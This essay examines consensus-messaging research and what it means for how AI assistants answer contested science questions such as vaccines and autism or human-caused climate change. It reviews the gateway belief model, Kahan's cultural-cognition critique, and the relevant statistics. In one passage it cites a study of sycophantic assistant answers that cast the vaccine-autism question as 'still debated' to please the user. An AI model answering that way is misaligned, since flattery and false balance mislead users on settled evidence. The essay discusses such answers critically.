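# Should AI assistants tell people what scientists agree on? Consensus messaging research and its critics

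## What a consensus statement is and why assistants face the choice

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a specific claim at a given time. Consensus messaging means telling people how many experts agree; the best-known example is "97% of climate scientists agree." For over a decade, psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on whether such messages change what people believe, and they still disagree. The dispute now also applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them questions on which the public and the experts differ.

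An assistant asked "Do vaccines cause autism?" can describe the evidence, report what experts think, or do both. For evidence, it might cite a 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children, in which researchers found no association between the aluminium in vaccines and autism (FactCheck.org, *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, 2025). For expert opinion, it might cite the World Health Organization committee on vaccine safety that reviewed 31 studies in late 2025 and concluded that they show no causal link (CIDRAP, *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025).

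There are examples of each kind of answer. In an exchange quoted in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, replied that there is "no credible scientific evidence" for a link. The quoted reply does not mention who agrees. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* reused a passage that researchers wrote for a 2014 experiment. The passage names expert bodies that agree and then goes through individual studies.

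The choice matters because few people can judge the evidence themselves, such as whether a Danish cohort study controlled for the right variables. If an assistant reports expert agreement instead, readers don't have to do that work, but they do have to trust the experts. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, treat agreement as a sign of truth rather than proof of it, and as a reliable sign only in fields where practices such as peer review and open competition make agreement hard to reach.

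### Asserting, reporting and closing the debate

In answering the vaccine question an assistant may perform any of three acts, which people easily confuse.

- It can assert a claim: "Vaccines do not cause autism." Whether that is true depends on what vaccines do to children.
- It can report that experts accept the claim: "Nearly all specialists who have reviewed the studies reject a link." Whether that is true depends on what the specialists think.
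- It can rule that the debate is closed: "There is nothing left to discuss." That is a judgement about how much attention further doubt deserves, and a survey of experts cannot establish it alone.

A report of what scientists agree on can be accurate even if they are wrong. In the 1940s, a journalist could have truthfully reported that most American geologists rejected continental drift, although the continents were moving.

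In ordinary speech, people often combine citing evidence, asserting a conclusion and judging those who doubt it. In November 2025 Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people and said there is no link between vaccines and autism. She added that anyone repeating the myth "is misinformed or intentionally trying to mislead parents". The studies strongly support her claim that there is no link, but they are not evidence about the motives of people who doubt it.

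*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear), gives a more restrained model answer. In it, the assistant says that the scientific consensus strongly rejects a link, mentions that the original study was fraudulent and has been retracted, and offers to explain further, while leaving the user free to argue.

The word "consensus" has several meanings, which complicates even reporting, seemingly the most modest of these acts. Landrum and Slater point out that it might mean that a majority of an expert panel voted for a proposition, that nearly all specialists would endorse it in a poll, or that the published literature supports it. They also describe a survey in which people said what share of scientists would have to agree for there to be a consensus. The average answer was 62%, but answers varied widely.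 So when an assistant writes "there is a scientific consensus", one reader may think that nearly all scientists agree and another that a modest majority do.

### What people believe that experts believe

Perceived consensus is the share of experts that a person believes agree. On climate change, people's estimates are much too low. In January 2022, researchers asked over 12,000 people in six European countries what share of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The average guess was 65% in the UK and 71% in Ireland, which came closest (King's College London, *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change*, 2022). In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compared those guesses with agreement of 97% to 99.9% in the peer-reviewed literature. The gap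 is roughly 30 percentage points.

The comparison is a little loose, since the survey question was about scientists and the benchmark comes from published papers, but no plausible correction would close a gap that wide. The average guess across six countries, published by PERITIA, the project behind the survey, was 68%. That is above the 62% agreement that people, on average, require for a consensus. The two figures come from different surveys of different populations, but they suggest that many people would say there is a consensus while badly underestimating how strong it is. These people would learn little from being told only that a consensus exists, but might learn a lot from the percentage.

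The gap seems smaller for vaccines. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, asked American adults what share of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Those who had seen no consensus message guessed 84% on average. The researchers' own figure, taken from expert surveys, was 90%.

Većkalov and colleagues note that people who underestimate the climate consensus are also less likely to accept climate change, worry about it or support action. Their doubt may cause the low estimate rather than result from it. Bobby Duffy, who directed the King's College London institute whose team ran the survey, warned that misperceptions can grow out of people's existing values, so correcting them may not change beliefs much.

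### Two opposite errors

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if they were equally credible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives an example in which a user writes that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The faulty answer mentions "various theories", lists some things that researchers have looked at, and calls the picture "complex and still debated". Much of this is defensible, since people have proposed theories and researchers have examined them, but the answer leaves out what the researchers found. Journalists made the same mistake long before chatbots did. In 2015, van der Linden and colleagues complained that reporters often set out arguments for and against vaccine safety without mentioning what medical scientists had concluded.

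Manufactured consensus means claiming more agreement than exists. An assistant can do this inadvertently by extending a claim beyond what experts have agreed on. Experts who agree that vaccines do not cause autism have not necessarily agreed that governments should require vaccination, which is partly a policy question. Van der Linden and colleagues tested messages about both safety and compulsory vaccination, and each needed its own support from surveys of experts.

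A single web page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has drawn accusations of both manufactured consensus and false balance. On 19 November 2025, the agency rewrote the page to open by saying that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC also said that health officials had spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy, which amounts to a charge of manufactured consensus. Critics answered that the new page was false balance. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that it was like objecting that nobody has proved ghosts don't exist.

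The critics have a much stronger case. No number of studies can prove that a link is impossible, and researchers have tested the proposed causes (the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the preservative thimerosal, aluminium, and the sheer number of vaccines) without finding a link. The CDC's page is partly right, as FactCheck.org concedes, because researchers have not tested every infant vaccine individually. A careful assistant would therefore say that scientists have looked for a link many times and found none, without claiming that they have tested each vaccine separately.

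The episode also shows why an assistant cannot simply treat a government agency's current wording as the consensus. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but still cited a study that its publisher had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* (2026). The World Health Organization's committee had reaffirmed the conclusion it reached in 2002, 2004 and 2012. Such a committee is an assessment body, an organisation that reviews the evidence in a field and issues a collective judgement.

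### How to read the experiments

Much of the argument over consensus messages is about statistics. An effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

In the 2015 vaccine experiment, van der Linden and colleagues showed 163 people a consensus message and showed 43 others nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that there is scientific evidence of a causal link between vaccines and autism. The average was 3.07 without the message and 2.15 with it, a difference of 0.92. A 2017 erratum by van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach gives the standard deviation as 1.71. Dividing 0.92 by 1.71 gives a *d* of 0.54, close to the 0.55 in the original paper.

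By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls those labels arbitrary, and notes that a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it meant fewer suicides. If you draw one person at random from each group and the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.54 means that the person who saw no message has the higher score about 65% of the time. With a *d* of 0.1, about the most that Većkalov and colleagues found for climate beliefs, the figure is 53%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

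The comparison group also had only 43 people, so the published standard errors are compatible with a true difference of about 0.2 to 1.6 points.

Mediation is an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 10 percentage points, and each extra point is associated with 0.02 more belief on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If people who saw the message end up 0.25 higher in belief than people who did not, the total effect is 0.25. The remaining 0.05 is the direct effect, which covers whatever the message did by other routes. The general formula, in the notation of *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, is *c* = *c*′ + *ab*, where *c* is the total effect, *c*′ the direct effect and *ab* the indirect effect. The total can be zero even when the indirect effect is real.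 In this example, that would happen if the message also provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when pushed towards a view, and this directly lowered belief by 0.2.

The weak point is *b*, the step from perceived consensus to belief. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a message, but not what each person then thinks experts believe. People who trust doctors may both give a higher estimate of how many experts agree and favour vaccines, which would make *b* look larger than it is. This warning appears in the title of a 2024 paper on vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*.

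Van der Linden and colleagues reported that perceived consensus fully mediated the effect of their message on belief in the autism link, but there is reason for caution. The message raised estimates of agreement by about 6 points and lowered belief by 0.92 on a seven-point scale. If the whole effect ran through the estimates, each point of estimated agreement would change belief by about 0.16, and two people whose estimates differed by 20 points would differ in belief by about three points, which is a very steep relationship. "Full" mediation often means only that the direct effect was too small to detect, and a study of 206 people will miss many such effects.

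A moderator changes the strength or direction of an effect but isn't a step in the causal chain, as *Anxiety, Affect, Self-Esteem, and Stress*, a study of depression, explains. If a message raised belief by 0.3 among liberals and lowered it by 0.3 among an equal number of conservatives, the average effect would be zero, hiding both changes. Landrum and Slater suspect that something similar happens with climate messages in the United States. The 2015 vaccine experiment found no significant difference by ideology, but splitting 43 people among liberals, moderates and conservatives leaves about 14 in each comparison group, too few to rule much out.

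### Why an assistant is not a poster

Most consensus experiments test a fixed message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and van der Linden and colleagues suggested putting theirs in waiting rooms. An assistant instead answers someone who has asked a question. Someone who asks about vaccines is probably unsure rather than committed to a view. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reports that 63% of American adults have heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but fewer than 5% call it definitely true. Most choose "probably true" or "probably false".

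People can also ask an assistant follow-up questions. Landrum and Slater observe that "97% agree" invites people to wonder what the other 3% think. Unlike a poster, an assistant can then describe the dissenters' arguments and how well those arguments have held up. This makes a brief consensus statement less risky, though many people will read only the first answer.

But the scale at which assistants operate is a reason for caution. A badly trained assistant can repeat the same slant to far more people than a badly worded poster in one clinic could mislead, and it does so in private conversations that no rival expert sees. The training company's choices also affect which experts the assistant credits and how firmly it speaks, and the person asking usually has no way to inspect those choices.

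Whether assistants should use consensus messages at all depends partly on an older debate. Supporters of the gateway belief model hold that correcting people's perception of how much scientists agree changes their own beliefs, which then change their support for action. Supporters of cultural cognition, most prominently the legal scholar Dan Kahan, reply that people credit or dismiss evidence and experts according to their group's values. Other critics object that nobody has clear authority to declare a consensus. Landrum and Slater would keep the message but replace the percentage of experts who agree with an explanation of how they came to agree.

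## The case for stating the consensus: the gateway belief model

The fullest argument for telling people what scientists agree on comes from the psychologist Sander van der Linden and two climate communication researchers, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach. Americans in their studies underestimate the consensus, guessing that about 67% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Under the researchers' gateway belief model, correcting this underestimate should also increase people's own belief in human-caused climate change, their worry about it and their support for action, with a smaller effect at each step.

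In a 2002 memo, the political strategist Frank Luntz told the Bush White House that public views on global warming would change once people thought the science was settled, and advised it to keep stressing scientific uncertainty. Van der Linden points out in *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)* (2021) that nobody tested this assumption for many years.

### How the model works

The first link in the model is between the message and perceived consensus. Someone who reads that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening raises her estimate of how many scientists agree. Nearly every consensus experiment has found this effect. It is also the easiest result to get, because a person who has just read "97%" can repeat it when asked for a percentage.

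The second link runs from perceived consensus to belief that climate change is happening, belief that people are causing it, and worry. In the model, the two beliefs also increase worry. The third link runs from the beliefs and worry to support for action, which the researchers measured by asking whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change. They expected the smallest effect here because the message doesn't mention any policy.

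Proponents of the gateway belief model prefer telling people what scientists think to arguing about the climate directly, because they believe people find it less threatening to revise their view of scientific opinion than to revise their own politics. A conservative can accept that climatologists agree without yet conceding anything about carbon taxes.

### The 2015 experiment

Earlier surveys could show only a correlation between perceived consensus and support for climate policy. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, reports an experiment on 1,104 Americans recruited online to match national quotas. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 11 groups. Ten groups saw some version of the 97% message, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group saw unrelated material. Everyone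 answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

The researchers pooled the ten message conditions (989 people) and compared them with the control group (115). The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points relative to the control group. The paper also gives before-and-after averages for the other measures: belief that climate change is happening rose from 73.1 to 77.0, belief in human causation from 64.0 to 68.0, worry from 62.8 to 67.3, and support for action from 75.2 to 76.9.

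Kahan found in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) that those four rises are averages across people who saw the message and people who didn't, so they don't measure the message's effect. In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach compared the two groups' changes. Worry and belief in human causation rose significantly more among people who saw the message. The differences for support and for belief that climate change is happening were not significant on the usual two-sided test, which the researchers attributed mostly to the small control group.

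### The 2019 replication

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) addressed this in *The gateway belief model* with a bigger and better-balanced study. They recruited 6,301 Americans and split them almost exactly in half. To hide the purpose of the study, they mixed the global warming questions with others about drunk-driving rules and the Apple Watch. They then told people in the message group that a computer would pick a random statement from a large database of media claims, but all 3,150 of them saw the same sentence about the 97% consensus. The control group sorted words instead. Everyone then answered some questions about a Star Wars film, followed by the global warming questions again.

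| Measure | Average change with the message | Average change without it | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100%) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that it is human-caused (1–7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All five differences are statistically significant, so the doubt about two of the 2015 results doesn't apply here. But after the first row the effects are small, and they shrink towards the end of the chain, roughly as the model predicts. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that small shifts matter across a whole population, and estimate that a *d* of 0.15 would move public support from 50% to 54%. Their own effect on support was 0.09, or a little over two percentage points by the same estimate. That isn't bad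 for a one-sentence message, though they measured it in the same survey session as the message.

Conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did. Some of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since liberals' estimates started at 76% and conservatives' at 62%. The message's effect on people's own beliefs did not differ reliably by ideology in a direct test.

The path coefficients show how strongly each step in the chain is associated with the next. The two columns share a pattern, but their sizes can't be compared directly because the 2015 figures are in points on the 100-point scales and the 2019 figures are in standard deviations.

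| Link | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Message → perceived consensus | 12.8 | 0.40 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that it is happening | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that it is human-caused | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Perceived consensus → worry | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Belief that it is happening → worry | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Belief that it is human-caused → worry | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Belief that it is happening → support | 0.08 | 0.03 |
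| Belief that it is human-caused → support | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Worry → support | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Perceived consensus → support, directly | none reported | 0.06 |

Take the route from the message to belief in human causation in 2019. Multiplying the two coefficients along it gives 0.40 × 0.22 = 0.088, which the paper rounds to 0.09. To turn that into points on the seven-point scale:

- Half the sample saw the message, so going from the control group to the message group is a step of two standard deviations on the message variable. Doubling 0.088 gives about 0.18 standard deviations of belief change.
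- The groups differed by 0.20 points on this belief, with a *d* of 0.23, so one standard deviation is about 0.87 points.
- 0.18 × 0.87 is about 0.15 points.

If the model is right, about three quarters of the 0.20-point difference went through perceived consensus. The researchers call this full mediation because they could not distinguish the remainder from zero.

Across all paths in the 2015 model, a 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus predicts only about half a point more support for action on the 100-point scale. The researchers had predicted that perceived consensus would affect support only through beliefs and worry, but in 2019 they found that the direct path (0.06) was larger than all the indirect paths combined (0.04). They interpreted this as a closer link between perceived consensus and support than they had expected, but it also means that beliefs and worry account for less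 than half of that link.

### Which links the researchers randomised

Random assignment decided only who saw the message, so we can conclude that the message caused the group differences in 2019, including the small one in support. We can't conclude how it caused them, because every coefficient below the first row of the second table is a correlation, open to the same doubt as in the 2015 vaccine experiment.

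The researchers correlated changes in people's answers rather than the answers themselves, which removes some of the problem. If lifelong trust in science raises all of someone's answers equally before and after the message, its effect cancels out. But a suggestible person may move every slider up after reading the message, which would produce positive coefficients even if no answer influenced another. The message also states that human-caused climate change is happening, and some readers may accept that directly, then raise their estimate of the consensus to match.

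Van der Linden and colleagues concede that they can't establish the order of the later steps without separate experiments that manipulate each one. Van der Linden has since called for such "causal chain" experiments in the field. The evidence that the message works through the predicted steps remains weaker than the evidence that it has an effect. *The Gateway Belief Model* (Zeng, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 1,506 people in China, found that the message raised both beliefs and support for action, but the results only partly fitted the predicted chain. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which covers nine studies, gives the full model more support.

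For an assistant, a consensus message's effect matters more than how it produces that effect, but the mechanism does bear on wording. If the message works by changing people's estimates of how many scientists agree, the percentage is the important part. If people are mostly responding to a plain statement from an authority, "climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet" might work just as well.

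### Why it can be rational to defer

Changing people's beliefs doesn't by itself justify a message, since propaganda changes beliefs too. The case for stating the consensus also depends on the change being reasonable, which means that expert agreement has to be evidence that the experts are right.

Van der Linden and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers. One expert can easily be wrong, but the errors of many experts tend to cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result in probability, illustrates this. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Someone who can't assess climate models herself does far better by following that majority than her own hunch, and doing so takes almost no effort.

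The argument is weakest in assuming that the experts reached their conclusions independently. Experts who copy one another, or who all answer to the same funder, may be little better than one expert. How much their agreement should change your mind therefore depends on how often you think they would agree on something false.

Suppose two listeners each give a claim a 40% chance of being true. Both think that if it is true, there is a 90% chance that experts will agree on it. The trusting listener thinks there would be only a 5% chance of experts agreeing on the claim if it were false, because rivals would expose the mistake. The wary listener puts that chance at 45%, because he thinks scientists follow fashion and grant money. Both now learn that the experts agree on the claim.

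- For the trusting listener, the chance that the claim is true and experts agree is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that it is false and they agree is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Her new belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92%.
- For the wary listener, the second figure is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. His new belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.27), or about 57%.

The two listeners started out equally confident, heard the same news and ended 35 points apart, and neither made a mistake in reasoning. The trusting listener thinks experts are 18 times as likely to agree on a claim if it is true, while the wary listener thinks they are only twice as likely to. A third person might think experts are more likely to agree on a claim if it is false, say with probability 0.95. Hearing that they agree should then make him slightly less confident (39%). So someone who responds weakly to a consensus message, or even moves away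 from the consensus, is not necessarily being irrational or tribal, and may just have a low opinion of the experts.

### What the message teaches people about scientists

The two listeners have fixed opinions of scientists, but real people are often unsure, and news of agreement can change what they think of the experts as well as of the claim. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested this on 2,545 Americans. They asked participants to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief from 0 to 100. They also rated climate scientists' skill (whether an unbiased scientist could discern the truth) and bias (whether a scientist would state a view regardless of the evidence), separately for scientists who accept climate change and those who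 don't.

Among the 847 people who got no further information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. It also raised the perceived skill of scientists who accept climate change by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11 points.

People who hear that scientists agree can reasonably come to think them both more skilled and more biased. Incompetent scientists working honestly would reach different conclusions, so broad agreement suggests that scientists are skilled, that something other than the evidence is keeping them in line, or both. To see how suspicion can grow, using the earlier numbers, suppose a listener thinks the trusting and wary listeners' views of scientists are equally likely to be right. When she hears that scientists agree, her belief in the claim rises from 40% to about 71%, but her confidence in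 the trusting view falls from 50% to 38%, because conformists agree more often.

Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changed perceptions of scientists, mainly of their skill, account for 45% of the effect of consensus on climate belief. Some readers might not rely on that figure, and the researchers' own follow-ups give reason for caution, since the share was 40% in one further sample and 9% in another. These are also mediation estimates, so they have the weakness already described. The variation between people is harder to dismiss. For 26% of participants, higher levels of agreement lowered belief on average, and 54% believed less at 99% agreement than at 97%. Some of that must be noise from asking the same question five times, but some people probably find near-unanimity suspicious.

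The researchers also ran a randomised test of whether they could improve on stating the number alone. They gave 837 people a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science, which did not discuss how likely human-caused climate change is. Belief was 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the control group at the same levels of agreement. A paragraph on the institutional checks against bias had a less certain effect. The gain is modest, but it suggests that wary listeners need some reason to treat the experts' agreement as evidence.

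### What silence leaves in place

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether humans are causing climate change, and it explains the greenhouse effect and the temperature record well but never mentions what climate scientists think. If the user is typical, she arrived believing that about a third of them dissent, and she may leave believing it. Such estimates shifted by only 0.6 points in the 2019 control group, compared with 16.8 among people who read one sentence stating the consensus. This is a rough guide, because the control group read nothing about the climate, and a confident explanation might lead a user to infer that experts agree, though she would still have to guess how many.

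The error matters most to people who trust experts. If the trusting listener wrongly thinks that experts have failed to agree, her belief should fall from 40% to about 7%, whereas knowing the truth would have raised it to 92%. The error makes less difference to the wary listener, whose belief would be 11% with it and 57% without it.

If an assistant doesn't state the consensus, people can still get a misleading impression of it elsewhere. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which some people saw a discredited petition disputing human-caused climate change, which claimed over 31,000 American scientists as signatories. Those people estimated the consensus at 63%, compared with 72% in a control group, and their support for action was 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. The experiment shows that a false impression of disagreement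 can lower support, but it is only partial evidence for the model's chain, because several of the links between perceived consensus and support were not significant.

The argument covers only claims on which experts agree, so an assistant can give the 97% figure to someone who asks what causes climate change and still leave the merits of a carbon tax open. But when experts do agree and their agreement is relevant to the question, an assistant that omits it leaves the user with a factual error that one sentence could have corrected.

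## The case against: cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and doesn't mind people hearing about it, but he objects to campaigns that rely on "97% of scientists agree" to end America's political divide over the issue. In a debate at Bristol University, he argued that such campaigns are based on a misunderstanding of the problem, take resources from better approaches and make the public argument more toxic. Curry (2015), a climatologist who also opposes consensus messaging, reprinted parts of his remarks. In Kahan's view, Americans who reject human-caused climate change mostly do so out of loyalty to people like themselves, and hearing what scientists think doesn't weaken that loyalty.

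### Two scales of values

Kahan and his colleagues measure the group values behind cultural cognition on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and concerns how far authority should follow social rank. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and concerns whether society should leave people to make their own decisions or take collective responsibility for them.

Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and they tend to doubt environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on both. Egalitarian communitarians are more suspicious of commerce and industry, so they believe in the same dangers more readily.

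In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that forming beliefs to match one's group is sensible for an individual, though disastrous for a country. What one voter or shopper believes about carbon dioxide will not change the climate. But if nearly everyone she works and worships with rejects human-caused climate change, she could lose friends or customers by accepting it, so she has more to gain from fitting in than from being right.

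Kahan gave about 2,000 Americans an 18-question test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, and found that those with the highest scores were the most divided over climate change. At the average score, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying that humans are the main cause of warming, while a conservative Republican had less than a 20% chance. One standard deviation higher, the figures were 90% and 13%. If people disagreed because they didn't understand science, the gap should have narrowed as scores rose, so the result counts heavily against the idea that more science education would bring the two sides together. It doesn't prove that reasoning skill widens the gap, since people who do well on such tests may also follow politics more closely and know their party's position better.

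Kahan thinks people treat only some science this way. Americans of every outlook accept medical X-rays and pasteurised milk, although they understand the biology no better than they understand the climate. They copy people they trust, which usually works because every large group has members who know the science, but it stops working when a position on the facts becomes a sign of which group someone belongs to.

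### The invented experts

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people's values affect whom they count as an expert. They showed a nationally representative sample of American adults some invented scientists with degrees from, and jobs at, prestigious universities. For each scientist, half the participants read a book excerpt in which he argued that a risk was high, and half read one in which he argued that it was low. Participants then said whether he was an expert on the issue.

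The last column below gives the approximate gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians in how likely they were to accept the scientist as an expert.

| Issue | "High risk" excerpt | "Low risk" excerpt | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Global warming is happening | There is no clear evidence that humans are warming the planet | Over 70 points for the high-risk excerpt, over 50 for the low-risk one |
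| Nuclear waste | Burying it deep underground is unsafe | Burying it is safe | 20 to 30 points |
| Concealed handguns | Letting people carry them increases crime | Letting people carry them reduces crime | About 60 points |

Hierarchical individualists were much less likely to accept the climate scientist as an expert when he warned of global warming, and egalitarian communitarians were much less likely to do so when he doubted it, although his qualifications were the same in both cases. Kahan (2015), in *What is the "science of science communication"?*, compares this to sports fans who watch a replay of a disputed call and see it in their own team's favor.

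In a survey from the same study, members of every group strongly believed that scientists agreed with their own group's position. Each group was wrong about as often as it was right when judged against expert reports from the National Academy of Sciences.

It's less clear that selective crediting alone could make people underestimate the climate consensus as much as they do. Suppose someone accepts as experts only a quarter of the scientists who say that humans are warming the planet, but five sixths of those who doubt it. If she came across them in their true ratio of 97 to 3, she would count about 24 believers and 2.5 doubters, and put the consensus at 91%. If television showed her equal numbers of each, she would put it at 23%. So this bias distorts her estimate far more when combined with false balance, and an accurate count of all the scientists would correct much of the error, provided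 she believed it.

The experiment's results also have a less tribal explanation. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a claim is false, and a scientist's credentials make her 80% sure that he is competent. She thinks that competent scientists are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones half the time. If he endorses the claim, she should become only 59% sure that he is competent, because she thinks he is probably mistaken. If he rejects it, she should become 87% sure. Someone who is 90% sure that the claim is true should react in the opposite way. The two would then differ by 28 points in how sure they are that the same scientist is competent, even if neither cared about group loyalty. That is about the size of the nuclear waste gap, but much smaller than the other two.

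Other experiments by Kahan's group suggest that loyalty does play a part. In one, British and American participants assessed evidence of global warming after reading about a way to deal with it. Those who read about cutting carbon emissions were more polarised over the evidence than a control group. Among those who read about geoengineering, meaning large-scale technological intervention in the climate, the polarisation dissipated. Neither text gave people a reason to rate the evidence differently, but geoengineering appeals to people who prize human ingenuity and dislike limits on industry. *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan, 2010) reports another experiment, on compulsory vaccination against the human papilloma virus, in which the researchers varied the clothes, hair and publication titles of fictional experts to suggest different values. When an expert who seemed hierarchical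 and individualistic criticised the vaccine, people who shared those values and already distrusted the vaccine became even more opposed to it.

### A decade of campaigns

Kahan also makes a simpler argument, from evidence outside the laboratory. Between 2004 and 2013, researchers published at least six studies measuring the consensus on climate change, and each got wide press coverage. Al Gore featured the first in *An Inconvenient Truth*, and his advocacy group made the consensus a prominent part of a $300 million campaign. From 2005 to May 2013, major news sources mentioned "scientific consensus" together with global warming or climate change over 6,000 times. Kahan compared the dates of the studies with Gallup polls from 2003 to 2013 that asked whether human activities or natural changes were the main cause of rising temperatures, and he saw no effect on public opinion.

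He argues that if the "97%" message works in experiments but a decade of repeating it didn't change public opinion, the experiments must be leaving out something that matters outside them.

Kahan concedes that nobody could separate the campaigns' effect from everything else in those years, including heatwaves, hurricanes and expensive efforts to discredit climate science. Without the consensus message, belief in human-caused warming might have fallen, in which case its staying flat would be a partial success. It might also have risen, if the message annoyed more people than it persuaded. The polls can't show which would have happened, because nobody can observe the same years without the campaigns.

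The laboratory results suggest how big a change to look for. In the 2019 replication of the gateway experiment, one sentence raised belief in human causation by 0.23 standard deviations, or about six percentage points of public opinion by the researchers' rule of thumb. If a campaign had this effect on half the population and the effect didn't fade, the national figure would rise by three points, which is roughly the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. Ten years of polls might still reveal a lasting rise of that size, but not if opposing campaigns were pushing opinion the other way.

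So the flat line is weak evidence that consensus messages have no effect, though it is better evidence that they don't have a large one. Kahan could fairly say that $300 million is too much to spend on an effect nobody can see.

Kahan's claim is about polarisation, but the polls show a national average, which can stay flat while liberals and conservatives move apart or together. Van der Linden and colleagues cite state-level data in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change rose together over about six years. During that time, liberals and conservatives also moved closer on whether a consensus exists. Awareness may not have caused the rise in belief, but opinion on both questions can evidently change.

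Kahan's best explanation for why campaigns and experiments get different results is that they deliver different messages. He describes a series of videos by Organizing for Action, a group that campaigned for President Obama's agenda. In them, an angry Obama says "Ninety-seven percent of scientists", a narrator says there isn't much debate left, and the video then names a Republican member of Congress as a climate change denier who is "radical & dangerous". A conservative viewer learns that people who say "97%" despise the politicians he votes for, whereas in an experiment he reads the number in a neutral sentence from a stranger.

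I find this persuasive as an account of political advertising, but it also limits how far the argument from failed campaigns can go.

If the campaigns failed because they insulted people, their failure is weak evidence about how people would respond to an assistant that politely mentions the consensus when they ask.

### Do people already know what scientists think?

Kahan also argues that the message tells people nothing new. His evidence comes from rewording survey questions, which he first illustrates with evolution. Asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, a fairly religious American with average scientific knowledge has about a 30% chance of saying "true", compared with 80% for a less religious one. When the question begins "According to the theory of evolution", the difference disappears. Religious people know what the theory says, but to answer the first version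 they had to choose between showing that knowledge and being true to their faith.

Kahan then wrote a climate quiz in which most questions began with "Climate scientists believe that" or a similar phrase. Most conservative Republicans knew that climate scientists blame carbon dioxide and expect coastal flooding. People who accepted human-caused warming scored no better on the quiz than people who rejected it. He concludes that both sides already know what climate scientists think, and that surveys that find otherwise are measuring identity. He suggests that conservatives hear a question about whether there is a consensus as a question about whether they and their friends are idiots.

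The wrong answers weaken this conclusion. About 80% of liberal Democrats and 70% of conservative Republicans also said that global warming will increase the risk of skin cancer, which climate scientists don't believe. Many participants seem to have known only that climate scientists are worried, and guessed the rest. Someone can know that much and still think that a third of climate scientists disagree. The quiz had no question about the percentage who agree, so it can't show that people know how few dissent. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which only 13% of Americans knew that the consensus is above 90%.

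### The 2017 reanalysis and the reply

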